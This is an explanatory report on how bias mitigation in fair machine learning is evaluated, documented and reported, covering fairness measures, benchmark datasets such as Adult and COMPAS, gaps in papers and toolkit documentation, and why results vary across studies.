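# Transparency in fair machine learning: how the effects of bias mitigation are reported and audited

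## What does a bias mitigation method change, and what should a report of it show?

Fair machine learning is the study of how models built from data treat different groups of people, and how to make that treatment more equal. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or extra care. The models learn from records of past cases, so they can repeat past discrimination. For example, Amazon had to withdraw a recruitment system because it was biased against women (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024, *Reranking individuals*).

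Bias mitigation methods change a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference between groups. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on such methods, collected by July 2022. A typical paper tests its method on a public dataset and reports the new model's accuracy and the size of the remaining gap between groups. Critics object that these results leave out most of what an auditor or a person affected by the model would want to know.

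### From data to a decision

Most of these models are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "accept" and "reject". To build one, a lender starts with training data that has one row per past borrower. Each row contains features (income, job, age) and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into a score, where a higher score indicates a better chance of repayment. The lender then approves applicants who score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.48 does not. If the lender raises the threshold, it turns away more people who would have defaulted and more who would have repaid.

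Deleting sex or race from the features does not make the decisions neutral, because other features carry the same information. In the United States, for example, zip code is often a good predictor of race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features "redundant encodings". Most work in the field therefore measures the decisions themselves for each group.

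### Two definitions of equal treatment

Let A stand for the group, Y for the true outcome (1 if the person repays) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if the model accepts). Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar (|) means "among people with". If a model accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, it misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Some papers instead report the ratio of the women's rate to the men's, which is 60% here.

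Hardt and colleagues had two objections to this measure, both of which they credit to earlier work. A lender can satisfy it by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out perfect prediction wherever the groups really do repay at different rates. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

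For y = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model accepts the same share of the people who would repay in each group. For y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the model accepts the same share of the people who would default in each group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, and a lender predicts every case correctly. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity because its acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points.

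The choice of fairness measure therefore matters. Hort and colleagues found that about 45% of publications used only one. They found 136 publications that measured the difference in acceptance rates and 51 that measured equalized odds.

### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing methods change the training data. A simple one is reweighing, which gives each row a weight that depends on its group and label. If 42% of all people in a training set but only 30% of the women have the favourable label, each woman with that label gets a weight of 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.4. The other rows are weighted by the same rule, which makes sex and label statistically independent in the weighted data. Mistakes on rows with higher weights count more in training, so the resulting model relies less on the original association between sex and label.

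In-processing methods change the training itself. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. The simplest change adds a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, the formula gives the model from before mitigation. As λ grows, the algorithm allows more errors in exchange for a smaller gap.

Post-processing methods leave the trained model alone and adjust what comes out of it. Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. Goethals and colleagues give a case where this is exactly the right repair: if prejudice in the data has pushed every woman's score 10% too low, a threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.5 for men undoes the damage. (Equalized odds can also require some randomness near the threshold.)

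Of the 341 publications in the survey, 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing; some combine them. Plain group thresholds don't change anyone's score, so applicants within each group stay in the same order. Reweighing and penalties produce a new model, which may change the order among the women and among the men.

### The test datasets

Researchers test bias mitigation methods on a small set of public datasets. Adult contains answers to a US census survey of March 1994 and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS risk tool, used in US courts, scored in 2013 and 2014. It is used to predict whether a defendant commits a new offence within two years. German Credit covers 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and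 1975 and is used to predict whether they paid every instalment on time. Bank records sales calls by a Portuguese bank and is used to predict whether the client took out a term deposit.

Among the 324 publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues examined, 77% used the Adult dataset, 51% COMPAS, 30% German Credit and 12% Bank. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) say that research still centres on the first three, and offer a corpus of 44 datasets to reduce this reliance.

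None of these labels is a fully accurate record of the truth. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that the COMPAS label records a new arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A model with equal true positive rates on that label is fair towards people who are arrested again, but may not be fair towards people who reoffend.

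### One gap, three ways to close it

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a loan. The original model accepts 300 of the men (50%) and 120 of the women (30%). Three bias mitigation methods each make the two acceptance rates equal.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap | Loans in all | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 20 points | 420 | – |
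| Reject 120 more men | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Accept 80 more women | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 0 | 500 | 80 |
| Move both groups to 42% | 252 (42%) | 168 (42%) | 0 | 420 | 96 |

The three mitigated models can also have the same accuracy. Each changed decision either corrects an error or introduces one, so accuracy stays the same if half of the changed decisions were right before. In that case, if the original model was right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants, all four models have an accuracy of 80%. A paper that reports "accuracy 80%, gap zero" could be describing any of the three mitigated models.

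The differences are large for the applicants. Rejecting 120 more men does not help any woman. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same contrast on a smaller scale with two mitigated models that are equally accurate and equally fair. One rejects a man whom the original model accepted, while the other accepts a woman whom the original model rejected.

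The difference also matters to the lender. If it has money for 420 loans, only the move to 42% fits its budget. On real data, the rates can differ far more than in the table. On the Adult dataset, Goethals and colleagues found that one method gave the favourable decision to 0.5% of people and another gave it to 39.3%, when 23.9% of the people in the data actually had the higher income. Comparing the accuracy of two such models therefore means comparing models that select very different numbers of people.

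Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Of the 120 men whom the harsher model newly rejects, 60 would have repaid, so it adds 60 wrongful refusals and removes 60 bad loans. Accepting 80 more women adds 40 bad loans and removes 40 wrongful refusals. The total number of errors stays at 200 in both cases, but the errors affect different people.

A mitigation method can also change decisions without changing either group's acceptance rate. For example, the mitigated model can reject 50 women whom the original accepted and accept 50 others in their place. Such a swap is not wrong in itself. If the original scores misjudged some women relative to other women, a repair has to reorder them, and Goethals and colleagues argue that reordering makes sense only in that case. The usual figures don't show whether a swap happened.

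The models' accuracy limits how many decisions a method can change. When two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right. If both are 80% accurate on 1,000 people, each makes 200 errors and is wrong in half of the disagreements, so they can disagree about at most 400 people. The method that moves both groups to 42% could therefore have changed 96 decisions or 400, and its report would look the same.

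A small table would show most of this. For each group, a report can count the people whom both models accept, those whom only the original accepts, those whom only the mitigated model accepts, and those whom both reject. When the acceptance rate for women rises to 42% without swaps, their counts are 120, 0, 48 and 232. With 50 women swapped, they are 70, 50, 98 and 182. Splitting each count by the true outcome also gives the accuracy, both fairness measures and the kind of error. For two groups, this makes sixteen numbers, which anyone who has run both models on the same people already has.

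Papers seldom report how mitigation changes each group's own results. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) reports that researchers often measure and plot changes in performance and fairness separately, which makes even the trade-off between them hard to see. Simson and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models to compare seven methods, and scored each model on two measures of predictive performance and two measures of the difference between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it tracked acceptance and true positive rates for each group, which showed that gains for one group came with losses for the other.

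### Three things that may be hidden

Complaints about transparency in this field conflate three issues: how the final model makes decisions, what the mitigation method changed, and how the researchers ran the experiment. Different people raise different issues, and fixing one can leave the others unresolved.

The complaint about the final model comes mainly from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She objects to black boxes, models whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) uses the example of COMPAS, a risk score that draws on 137 variables and whose owner does not publish the formula. Typing mistakes and wrong criminal records can affect such a score unnoticed, and a defendant cannot check the calculation. Rudin and colleagues want transparency to come before other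 forms of fairness, partly because people can argue more usefully about the fairness of a formula they can see. How COMPAS handles race and age is still disputed.

The standard measures were designed to work without that access. Hardt and colleagues called theirs "oblivious" because it uses only the decisions, the true outcomes and group membership, not the features or the form of the model. They considered this a practical strength, since the formula and the training data are often not public. They also proved that two situations can produce identical statistics, so that no oblivious test can distinguish them, even when most people would judge them differently because the features relate to the protected attribute in different ways.

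Krco and colleagues and Goethals and colleagues both argue that the mitigation itself lacks transparency. Krco and colleagues grant that the mitigated model is often a black box, but add that the change from the old model to the new one is opaque in its own right. They want a report to answer five questions: how many people get a different decision, how many of these changes are for the better and how many for the worse, what share of people the new model accepts, what sort of people the changes affect, and whether any subgroup still faces a gap. Most of the answers require only the two models' outputs on the same set of people, so an auditor can count the changes even if both models are black boxes. Conversely, if a lender published a short new scoring rule in full, nobody could tell from that rule alone who had lost a loan when it replaced the old one.

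Third, a report should specify how the experiment was set up. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, object that papers often name a dataset without saying which version they used, which features they kept, or how they formed the groups. Without these details, readers cannot tell whose decisions changed, and even a complete table of the changes is of little use to them. For example, the gap between age groups on the Bank dataset depends on how those groups are defined. Krco and colleagues take people aged 33 to 60 as the privileged group, while some papers that Simson and colleagues examined set the lower limit at 25.

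Documentation lets a reader catch a bad choice. Fabris and colleagues warned in 2022 that nobody can recover the sex of the borrowers in German Credit, because women who are married, separated or divorced share a code with single men. Chen and colleagues nevertheless listed sex as a protected attribute for that dataset in 2025. Because they listed it, a reader who knows of the flaw can set that result aside and keep the others.

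## What do research papers and software documentation leave out?

To check what a bias mitigation method did, a reader first has to work out what the model predicted, from which features, and for which groups. In a 2024 study, Simson and colleagues tried to recover these details for 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at fairness conferences and the main machine learning conferences. Because most of the papers use several datasets, the study counts each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, for a total of 280 experiments on 36 datasets.

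Simson and two research assistants searched each paper, its appendices and any code they could find. They graded each detail as stated, as guessable by someone who knows the dataset, or as missing. In 262 of the experiments, a model predicts an outcome from features. For 41 of these (16%), the annotators could not work out what the outcome was, and for 23 (9%) they could not tell which attributes the researchers treated as protected. They had the most trouble with the features, which they could not reconstruct for 98 experiments and had to guess for another 34, so half of the experiments lacked a clear description of the model's inputs.

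The list of features matters even when a paper reports that the protected attribute was removed. The Adult dataset, for example, has a family relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model that uses this column still has access to the sex of most married people.

These counts of missing details cannot show whether a different choice of features or groups would have changed a paper's result. Simson and colleagues tested that separately on the Bank dataset, which nine papers had used in seven different ways, and found that data preparation strongly affected which models looked fairest.

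The details that papers report can also be wrong. Ten of the 22 papers that use the German Credit dataset report extracting the borrowers' sex, which the data do not contain.

Papers from before mid-2021 may not represent current practice, so Simson and colleagues also checked papers with "fair" in their titles from two 2023 conferences. Adult was still the most common dataset, with 13 uses, followed by Folktables, a newer collection drawn from US census data, with 10 and COMPAS with 8. The check covered only the choice of datasets and protected attributes, not the papers' documentation or code, so it is unclear whether researchers had started to describe their features better.

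The old datasets remain in use. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluates bias mitigation methods on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

### Racial groups that drop out of the data

The COMPAS dataset sorts defendants into six racial groups: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that use it, and could tell how 59 of them handled race. Only one of the 59 kept the data as recorded. Another 38 deleted the people in some groups, and 20 kept everyone but merged groups. This left 53 of the 59 papers with just two groups. Only the paper that changed nothing kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

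Researchers who delete everyone except African-American and Caucasian defendants from the COMPAS data measure the gap between Black and white defendants. Researchers who merge everyone who is not African-American into "Other" compare Black defendants with a mixture of white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants. Either team could call its result the racial gap on COMPAS. Deletion also removes Hispanic defendants from both the training data and the test data, so even a complete table of changed decisions would leave them out.

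Some groups are missing from the data before anyone prepares it. None of the 36 datasets records religion, although every anti-discrimination text that Simson and colleagues consulted protects it. Three datasets describe disability or health, but no experiment used those columns as protected attributes.

### What papers measure, and what they compare it with

Hort and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate their methods. For 309 publications, they asked the corresponding authors to check the survey's description of their work for errors.

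Papers test on only 2.7 datasets on average, and 90% use four or fewer. About 70% apply their method to only one type of model. Hort and colleagues counted 81 existing datasets across the literature, but 48 of them appear in only one paper each, so two papers that go beyond the usual datasets will rarely share the extra ones.

The choice of fairness measure varies even more. The survey found 109 measures, of which the average paper reports two. In a smaller survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) examined 33 methods from 25 prominent papers. They concluded that nobody can compare the methods directly from the published results, because the measures, models and datasets differ. They want researchers to justify their choice of measure and to name situations that suit their method.

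Even a familiar name does not tell the reader which formula a paper used. Suppose a model has these error profiles:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 80% | 20% |
| Women | 70% | 30% |

The model violates equalized odds because both rates differ between the groups. Hort and colleagues' formula for measuring the violation adds the two differences with their signs: (80 − 70) + (20 − 30) = 0. Waller and colleagues ignore the signs and describe either adding the differences, which gives 20 percentage points, or averaging them, which gives 10. Simson and colleagues' 2024 formula uses only the true positive rates and also gives 10. If a paper reports an "equalized odds difference" without its formula, the number could come from any of these calculations, and the first makes this model look perfectly fair.

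A paper also needs results for the original model to show what mitigation changed. Of the 324 papers with experiments, 254 include this comparison. The remaining 70 (22%) may show how fair the mitigated model is, but readers cannot tell how much of that fairness is due to the method. Neither Hort and colleagues nor Simson and colleagues recorded how many papers count the people who received a different decision after mitigation.

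A few papers use other simple comparisons. Thirty train a model without the protected attribute, which shows whether the new method does better than just deleting a column. Four use a model that gives everyone the same decision, which shows that even a model with no practical value can easily reach a gap of zero between groups.

Many papers that propose a bias mitigation method do not compare it with any other. The share is 44% for papers proposing pre-processing methods, 36% for in-processing and 31% for post-processing. These papers can show an improvement over the original model, but not whether an older or simpler method would have achieved the same.

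Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, and the result depends partly on which people are in each part. Of the 324 papers, 232 state how they divided the data, and only 143 state how many different divisions they tried. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because datasets such as Adult come with a standard division. They matter more for small datasets. A test set with 20% of German Credit has 200 people, and in a group of 40 of them, one changed decision moves the acceptance rate by 2.5 percentage points. Readers who don't know whether a result comes from one division or ten can't judge how much of a small improvement is due to chance.

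### How often the code is available

Code can make up for an incomplete description, since it records each step of the data preparation. Simson and colleagues found code for 108 of the 280 experiments they examined (39%). Hort and colleagues found it for 192 of 341 publications (56%). In 64 of those cases, the paper had no link and they had to search the web.

The two surveys cover different papers and used different tests. Simson and colleagues rejected code that implements a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments, while Hort and colleagues looked for any implementation. The stricter test is more relevant to missing details, because the code for a method does not show which columns its inventors deleted before they tested it. Neither survey reports running the code, so the share of results that a reader could reproduce may be lower than both figures.

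Code sharing became more common for a time. Hort and colleagues found code for 46% of the publications from 2018, 49% from 2019 and 71% from 2020.

Releasing code is still optional. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has a checklist item on whether a paper provides open data and code with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. "No" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers cannot reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026), which uses the Adult dataset, answers "No" and includes the experimental protocol and full tables of results, but no public code. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) comes with code, settings and scripts, and takes its raw data from public census sources. Two papers cannot show how common each answer is, but they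 do show that readers still cannot count on getting the code.

### What the software manuals omit

People outside research can take ready-made methods from software toolkits, so they depend more on the toolkit's documentation than on the original paper. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined the online documentation of 20 methods, thirteen from AIF360, four from Fairlearn, and one each from three newer packages. For every method, the team looked for eight pieces of information in the reference pages, user guides and example notebooks. The table shows how often they found nothing. Some items do not apply to every method; for instance, a method that only adjusts decisions can work with any type of dataset.

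| Information | Methods it applies to | Not found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of protected attribute the method can handle | 20 | 13 |
| How the method works overall | 20 | 5 |
| Whether it guarantees a level of fairness | 20 | 5 |
| Types of dataset it accepts | 8 | 4 |
| Fairness definition it pursues | 20 | 3 |
| Models it works with | 14 | 1 |
| Stage at which it intervenes | 20 | 0 |
| Technical requirements | 20 | 0 |

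The most common omission is whether a method can handle an attribute with more than two groups. Defrance and colleagues assumed that every method can handle two. They marked the information as missing for 13 methods, whose documentation gave only two-group examples and did not make clear whether the method could handle more. A user who wants to keep all six racial groups in COMPAS cannot tell from these methods' documentation whether the software will allow it.

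Only five of the 20 methods had all the information that applied to them. Reweighing needs little more than a division for each row, yet the team could not find the overall approach, the fairness definition, the guarantee or the kinds of protected attribute for the AIF360 version. They also marked 32 entries in their table as deducible only by someone with advanced knowledge of the field, so the people who most need the documentation probably can't fill those gaps themselves.

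Like the surveys of papers, the table records whether information exists, not whether it is correct. It also does not show that anyone chose the wrong method because information was missing. Such harm is plausible, though, since *BiMi Sheets* cites earlier user studies in which practitioners complained that documentation was incomplete or too technical and struggled to find methods that suited their task and data.

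Defrance and colleagues propose a standard information sheet with six parts:

1. Metadata: the method's name, the authors of the software, the version, the licence and the paper that introduced the method.
2. Method description: what the method does, for which task (such as classification or ranking) and on which type of data.
3. Pipeline architecture: whether it changes the data, the training or the outputs, and which models it works with.
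4. Fairness type: the fairness definition and its formula, the kinds of protected attribute, and whether the method guarantees a result, lets the user adjust its strength, or does neither.
5. Implementation constraints: the programming language, compatible software packages and required data format.
6. Tested use cases: the datasets on which someone has tried the method, and how it performed.

All parts except the metadata combine fixed labels with free text. The labels make the sheets searchable, so a user could list all methods that handle several protected attributes at once. The free text can include warnings that don't fit a label. For example, one Fairlearn method removes correlations between the protected attribute and the other features. It runs with any model but works best with linear ones, which add up weighted features.

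The team published 24 completed sheets on a searchable website. How useful the format becomes depends on whether other researchers and the developers of the large toolkits adopt it.

The sheet describes a piece of software before anyone applies it to a particular population, so it would solve a different problem from the one Simson and colleagues found. A lender could use it to rule out methods that do not fit the lender's model or definition of fairness. But none of its six parts requires the number of people who received a different decision, or each group's acceptance rate before and after mitigation, though the sixth has space for such results. Defrance and colleagues themselves warn that documentation cannot replace a study of the whole decision process, which may show that a technical fix is not the right answer.

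### FairGround: putting the data preparation on record

The most direct response to the data problem is FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues released in October 2025. The datasets range from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million. Pairing them with their protected attributes gives 136 test scenarios, because one dataset can be used to test for bias by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The team left out another 11 datasets for reasons such as doubtful origin or restricted access.

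The team entered 35 pieces of information about each dataset by hand, such as where and when the data originated, which column to predict and which attributes are protected. Different versions of a dataset have separate entries. The software calculates another 27 properties, including the size of each group, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable labels, and how well the other features predict the protected attribute. The last of these would reveal a column like "husband" or "wife" in Adult.

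A software package downloads the data from the original source and prepares it according to settings that the user can see and change. These settings determine which columns to keep, how to turn the outcome into two classes, and whether to combine several protected attributes into one. They also determine whether the package handles a missing value by dropping the column, dropping the person's row, or filling in a substitute such as the median. The package then divides the data into standard training and test sets. If a paper names the package version and lists the settings used, a reader can recreate the same data without guessing.

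Simson and colleagues stress that FairGround's defaults are a visible starting point and may not suit every purpose. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and all of them are tables, so the corpus does not cover images or free text. For methods that accept only two groups, the default setting still merges people into a majority and a minority, which is close to what the same researchers criticised in the COMPAS papers. But the merger is now a recorded setting, so a reader can see it, switch it off, and repeat the experiment with any method that can handle more than two groups.

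## Why does the same method look good in one study and poor in another?

Recording the data preparation, as FairGround does, is useful only if those choices affect the results. Several teams have tested this by holding most of an experiment fixed and changing one part: the data preparation, the fairness measure, the original model, the people in the test set, or the random numbers used in training. Each part affected the results, though some of the largest effects have fairly ordinary explanations.

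### Seven versions of the Bank dataset

The nine papers that used the Bank dataset drew on two versions of the file. They treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and those that used age divided clients into two groups in three different ways. These choices gave seven scenarios. Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models in each scenario, without any bias mitigation. They then ranked the models by their average results over ten splits of the data, once by F1 score and once by distance from equalized odds. The F1 score combines the share of predicted subscribers who actually subscribe with the share of actual subscribers whom the model finds.

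A rank correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Between scenarios, the average correlation was 0.75 for rankings by F1 score and 0.04 for rankings by equalized odds.

If a bank picks the model with the best F1 score in a published comparison of 13 models, that model will probably also do well on the bank's own version of the data, but if the bank picks by equalized odds, it might as well choose at random. In one run, the second-fairest model in one scenario was the second least fair in another.

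The fairest and least fair models in a scenario differed by only about 0.10 on average, so many models were close together and a small change could reorder them. Some scenarios also differ in which group they test for unfair treatment, and a model can treat older clients fairly but unmarried ones unfairly. Readers can account for this only if a paper describes its scenario, and many papers leave out such details. The fairness rankings were also unstable when published bias mitigation methods replaced the ordinary models.

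### Four fairness measures

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* evaluates the same models with different measures. The study applied 17 methods (12 if variants of one method count once) to eight tasks from five datasets, using seven types of model. It repeated each combination 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time, and counted how often mitigation produced a statistically significant improvement.

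| Gap between groups in | Combinations with a significant improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| True and false positive rates (average of the two gaps) | 50% |
| Error rate | 24% |

Researchers could conclude from the same models that mitigation usually works if they measure acceptance rates, or that it usually fails if they measure error rates. The choice of measure also affects which method ranks best. Learning Fair Representations, which rewrites the features to hide group membership, had the best average rank of the 17 methods on acceptance rates and the worst on error rates.

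In the Adult dataset, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the higher income. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, because all of these are zero for both groups. But it is wrong about 31% of the men and 11% of the women, so the error rates differ by 20 percentage points. A method that pushes everyone towards the same decision will therefore tend to do well on the first three measures and badly on the difference in error rates.

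A method's rank also depends on the measure of predictive performance. One variant of a post-processing method had an average rank of 2 among the 17 for preserving recall (the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the two classes) but 11 for preserving accuracy.

### Unequal starting points

Papers often report how much a method reduced the gap. That figure depends on the original model as well as on the method, and different teams start from different models.

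*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* shows how misleading this can be. It compares eight conventional methods with eight that use a large language model. In the second kind, the researchers describe a person in words, add 16 examples from the training data, and ask the language model for a prediction. They try to reduce bias by choosing or relabelling the examples, for instance by taking half of them from the disadvantaged group. The table gives average results on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

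| | Gap in acceptance rates before | Gap after | Reduction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional methods | 18.1 points | 10.8 points | 40% | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Language-model methods | 26.2 points | 15.4 points | 41% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

The conventional methods end up with a smaller gap and higher accuracy than the language-model methods. But a paper that tested only the language-model methods could report that they cut the gap by 41% and raised accuracy, while a paper on the conventional methods would report a similar cut and a loss of accuracy. The language-model methods look better only because they start from a worse model. Earlier papers on language-model methods rarely included conventional ones, so their readers could not see that the conventional methods had better final results.

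Methods also differ in how much of the gap they close, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. If one method leaves a gap of 5 points and an accuracy of 82%, and another leaves 10 points and 84%, neither is plainly better. The 2022 study of 17 methods therefore compares each one with a deliberately crude alternative called Fairea, which replaces a random selection of the original model's decisions with the most common label in the data. Replacing half of them cuts a 20-point gap in acceptance rates to 10 points. On Adult, where 75% of people have the lower income, it also cuts an accuracy of 85% to about 80%. So a method that halves the gap but loses more than five points of accuracy has done worse than random replacement.

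Reweighing, the simple pre-processing method, either beat this crude alternative or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. The weakest method did so in 13%. Across all methods, fairness and performance were both worse than in the original model in a quarter of cases. The most successful method was the best choice in only 30% of the scenarios.

### The people in the test set

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* attributes the good results that earlier papers reported for language-model methods partly to their test sets, which contained equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. The researchers tested the same methods on 512 people from a balanced sample of the Adult dataset and on 512 people drawn at random, and repeated this three times. On the random samples, the gap between groups in acceptance rates was 138% larger than on the balanced ones, the gap in true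 positive rates was 50% larger, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 36% larger.

These figures combine two tasks, bias by sex and bias by race, which gave different results. The table shows the eight methods' average gaps in percentage points.

| Gap between groups in | Sex, balanced | Sex, random | Race, balanced | Race, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | 6.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
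| True positive rate | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| True and false positive rates (average) | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 10.7 |

The gap in acceptance rates more than doubled in both tasks, and much of that is arithmetic. A group's acceptance rate depends on how many of its members have the favourable outcome:

acceptance rate = share with the favourable outcome × true positive rate + remaining share × false positive rate

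Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes. In a balanced sample, where half of each group has the higher income, it accepts 40% of both men and women. At the real shares of 31% for men and 11% for women, it accepts 28.6% of the men and 16.6% of the women. Balancing the sample removes this 12-point gap without changing the model.

This arithmetic does not apply to true positive rates, because they count only people with the favourable outcome. They barely moved for sex. The increase for race may be partly chance, since a random sample contains few high earners from the smaller group. Even for women, the shares in Adult imply only about 17 high earners in a random sample of 512 people, compared with 128 in a balanced one. A balanced sample is therefore better for estimating only true positive rates. But in practice a lender or regulator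 would see acceptance rates in a population where incomes are unequal, and a balanced sample estimates those incorrectly.

### Chance, settings and small changes in the data

The effect of luck in a small test set can be calculated. If a model accepts a share p₁ of the n₁ people in one group and p₂ of the n₂ people in the other, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

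If a model accepts 50% of the 200 men and 40% of the 100 women in a test set, the measured gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. Two careful teams with different random test sets could easily report gaps of 3 and 17 points for the same model. Training also adds randomness, because many methods start from random numbers, and starting from different ones can change the decisions about individuals even when the group averages stay the same.

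Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Reject Option Classification is a post-processing method that changes decisions close to the threshold, and the user chooses which gap to close. In the 2022 study, the version that targeted acceptance rates had an average rank of 4 among the 17 methods on that measure, while the version that targeted true positive rates had an average rank of 11. If a paper gives only the method's name, readers can't tell which version it used.

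Good settings also don't necessarily carry over to similar data. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, generated pairs of artificial datasets that resemble a real one and looked for the training settings that most influenced fairness. For two such versions of COMPAS, only one setting was among the four most influential in both.

The same team tested whether mitigation itself is robust to small changes in the data. Their procedure starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which features influence which. The data alone often don't determine which way an arrow points. The records in Adult, for example, fit both a graph in which sex influences occupation and one in which occupation influences sex. The procedure fits a statistical model to each possible graph, generates new datasets, and discards artificial people who differ too much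 from the real ones. It then searches for two datasets on which a mitigation method has contradictory effects. If it finds no such pair within four hours, the method counts as robust for that case.

Monjezi and colleagues ran this search on two post-processing methods, using five datasets and three types of model. Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, was robust in 5 of the 15 cases. A related method, Calibrated Equalized Odds, was robust in 2. For one type of model on the Adult dataset, group thresholds reduced the gap in true positive rates by 10 points on one artificial dataset and increased it by 27 points on another.

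These results are worst cases. The search is designed to find failures, so 5 out of 15 does not mean that the method fails two times out of three in ordinary use. The datasets are also artificial, and the only fairness measure was the gap in true positive rates. Still, a lender's customers next year will differ somewhat from the people in its training data, and a good result on one fixed dataset gives little assurance that the method will work as well for them.

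### The wording of a prompt

Evaluating a generative model also involves choosing what to ask it. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with requests about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They made the requests in four formats and counted how often the answers contained words from a list of stereotypes. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups.

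| Request | Highest rate of stereotyped words |
| --- | --- |
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any group with a rate above 5% would flag all four groups after testing only stories, and none after testing only memos. With the prompts fixed, changing the random seed had a much smaller effect, and the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The experiment covers one fairly small model and relies on a word list, which cannot tell a stereotype from a sentence that criticises one. It shows that the choice of prompts can reverse the verdict, but not how often this happens with other models.

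### Choosing which result to report

There are many defensible ways to run a fairness test, so a team can try several and publish the result that suits it. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this with p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Scientists who p-hack usually want to find an effect, but in fairness testing a company may want to find no bias and a critic may want to find some.

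Meding and Hagendorff describe two forms. In the first, the team keeps one fairness measure and varies the groups it compares. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, whatever the attribute. The simulation had no built-in bias, but some attributes showed large gaps between groups by chance. Anyone who searched all 1,000 could find a group that seemed to suffer discrimination, or a group with a gap of exactly zero.

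In the second form, the team keeps the groups the same and varies the measure. The researchers trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people use, then compared Black and white patients on 12 measures. Four indicated a bias against white patients and eight a bias against Black patients, so a dishonest engineer could pick whichever measure suited their argument.

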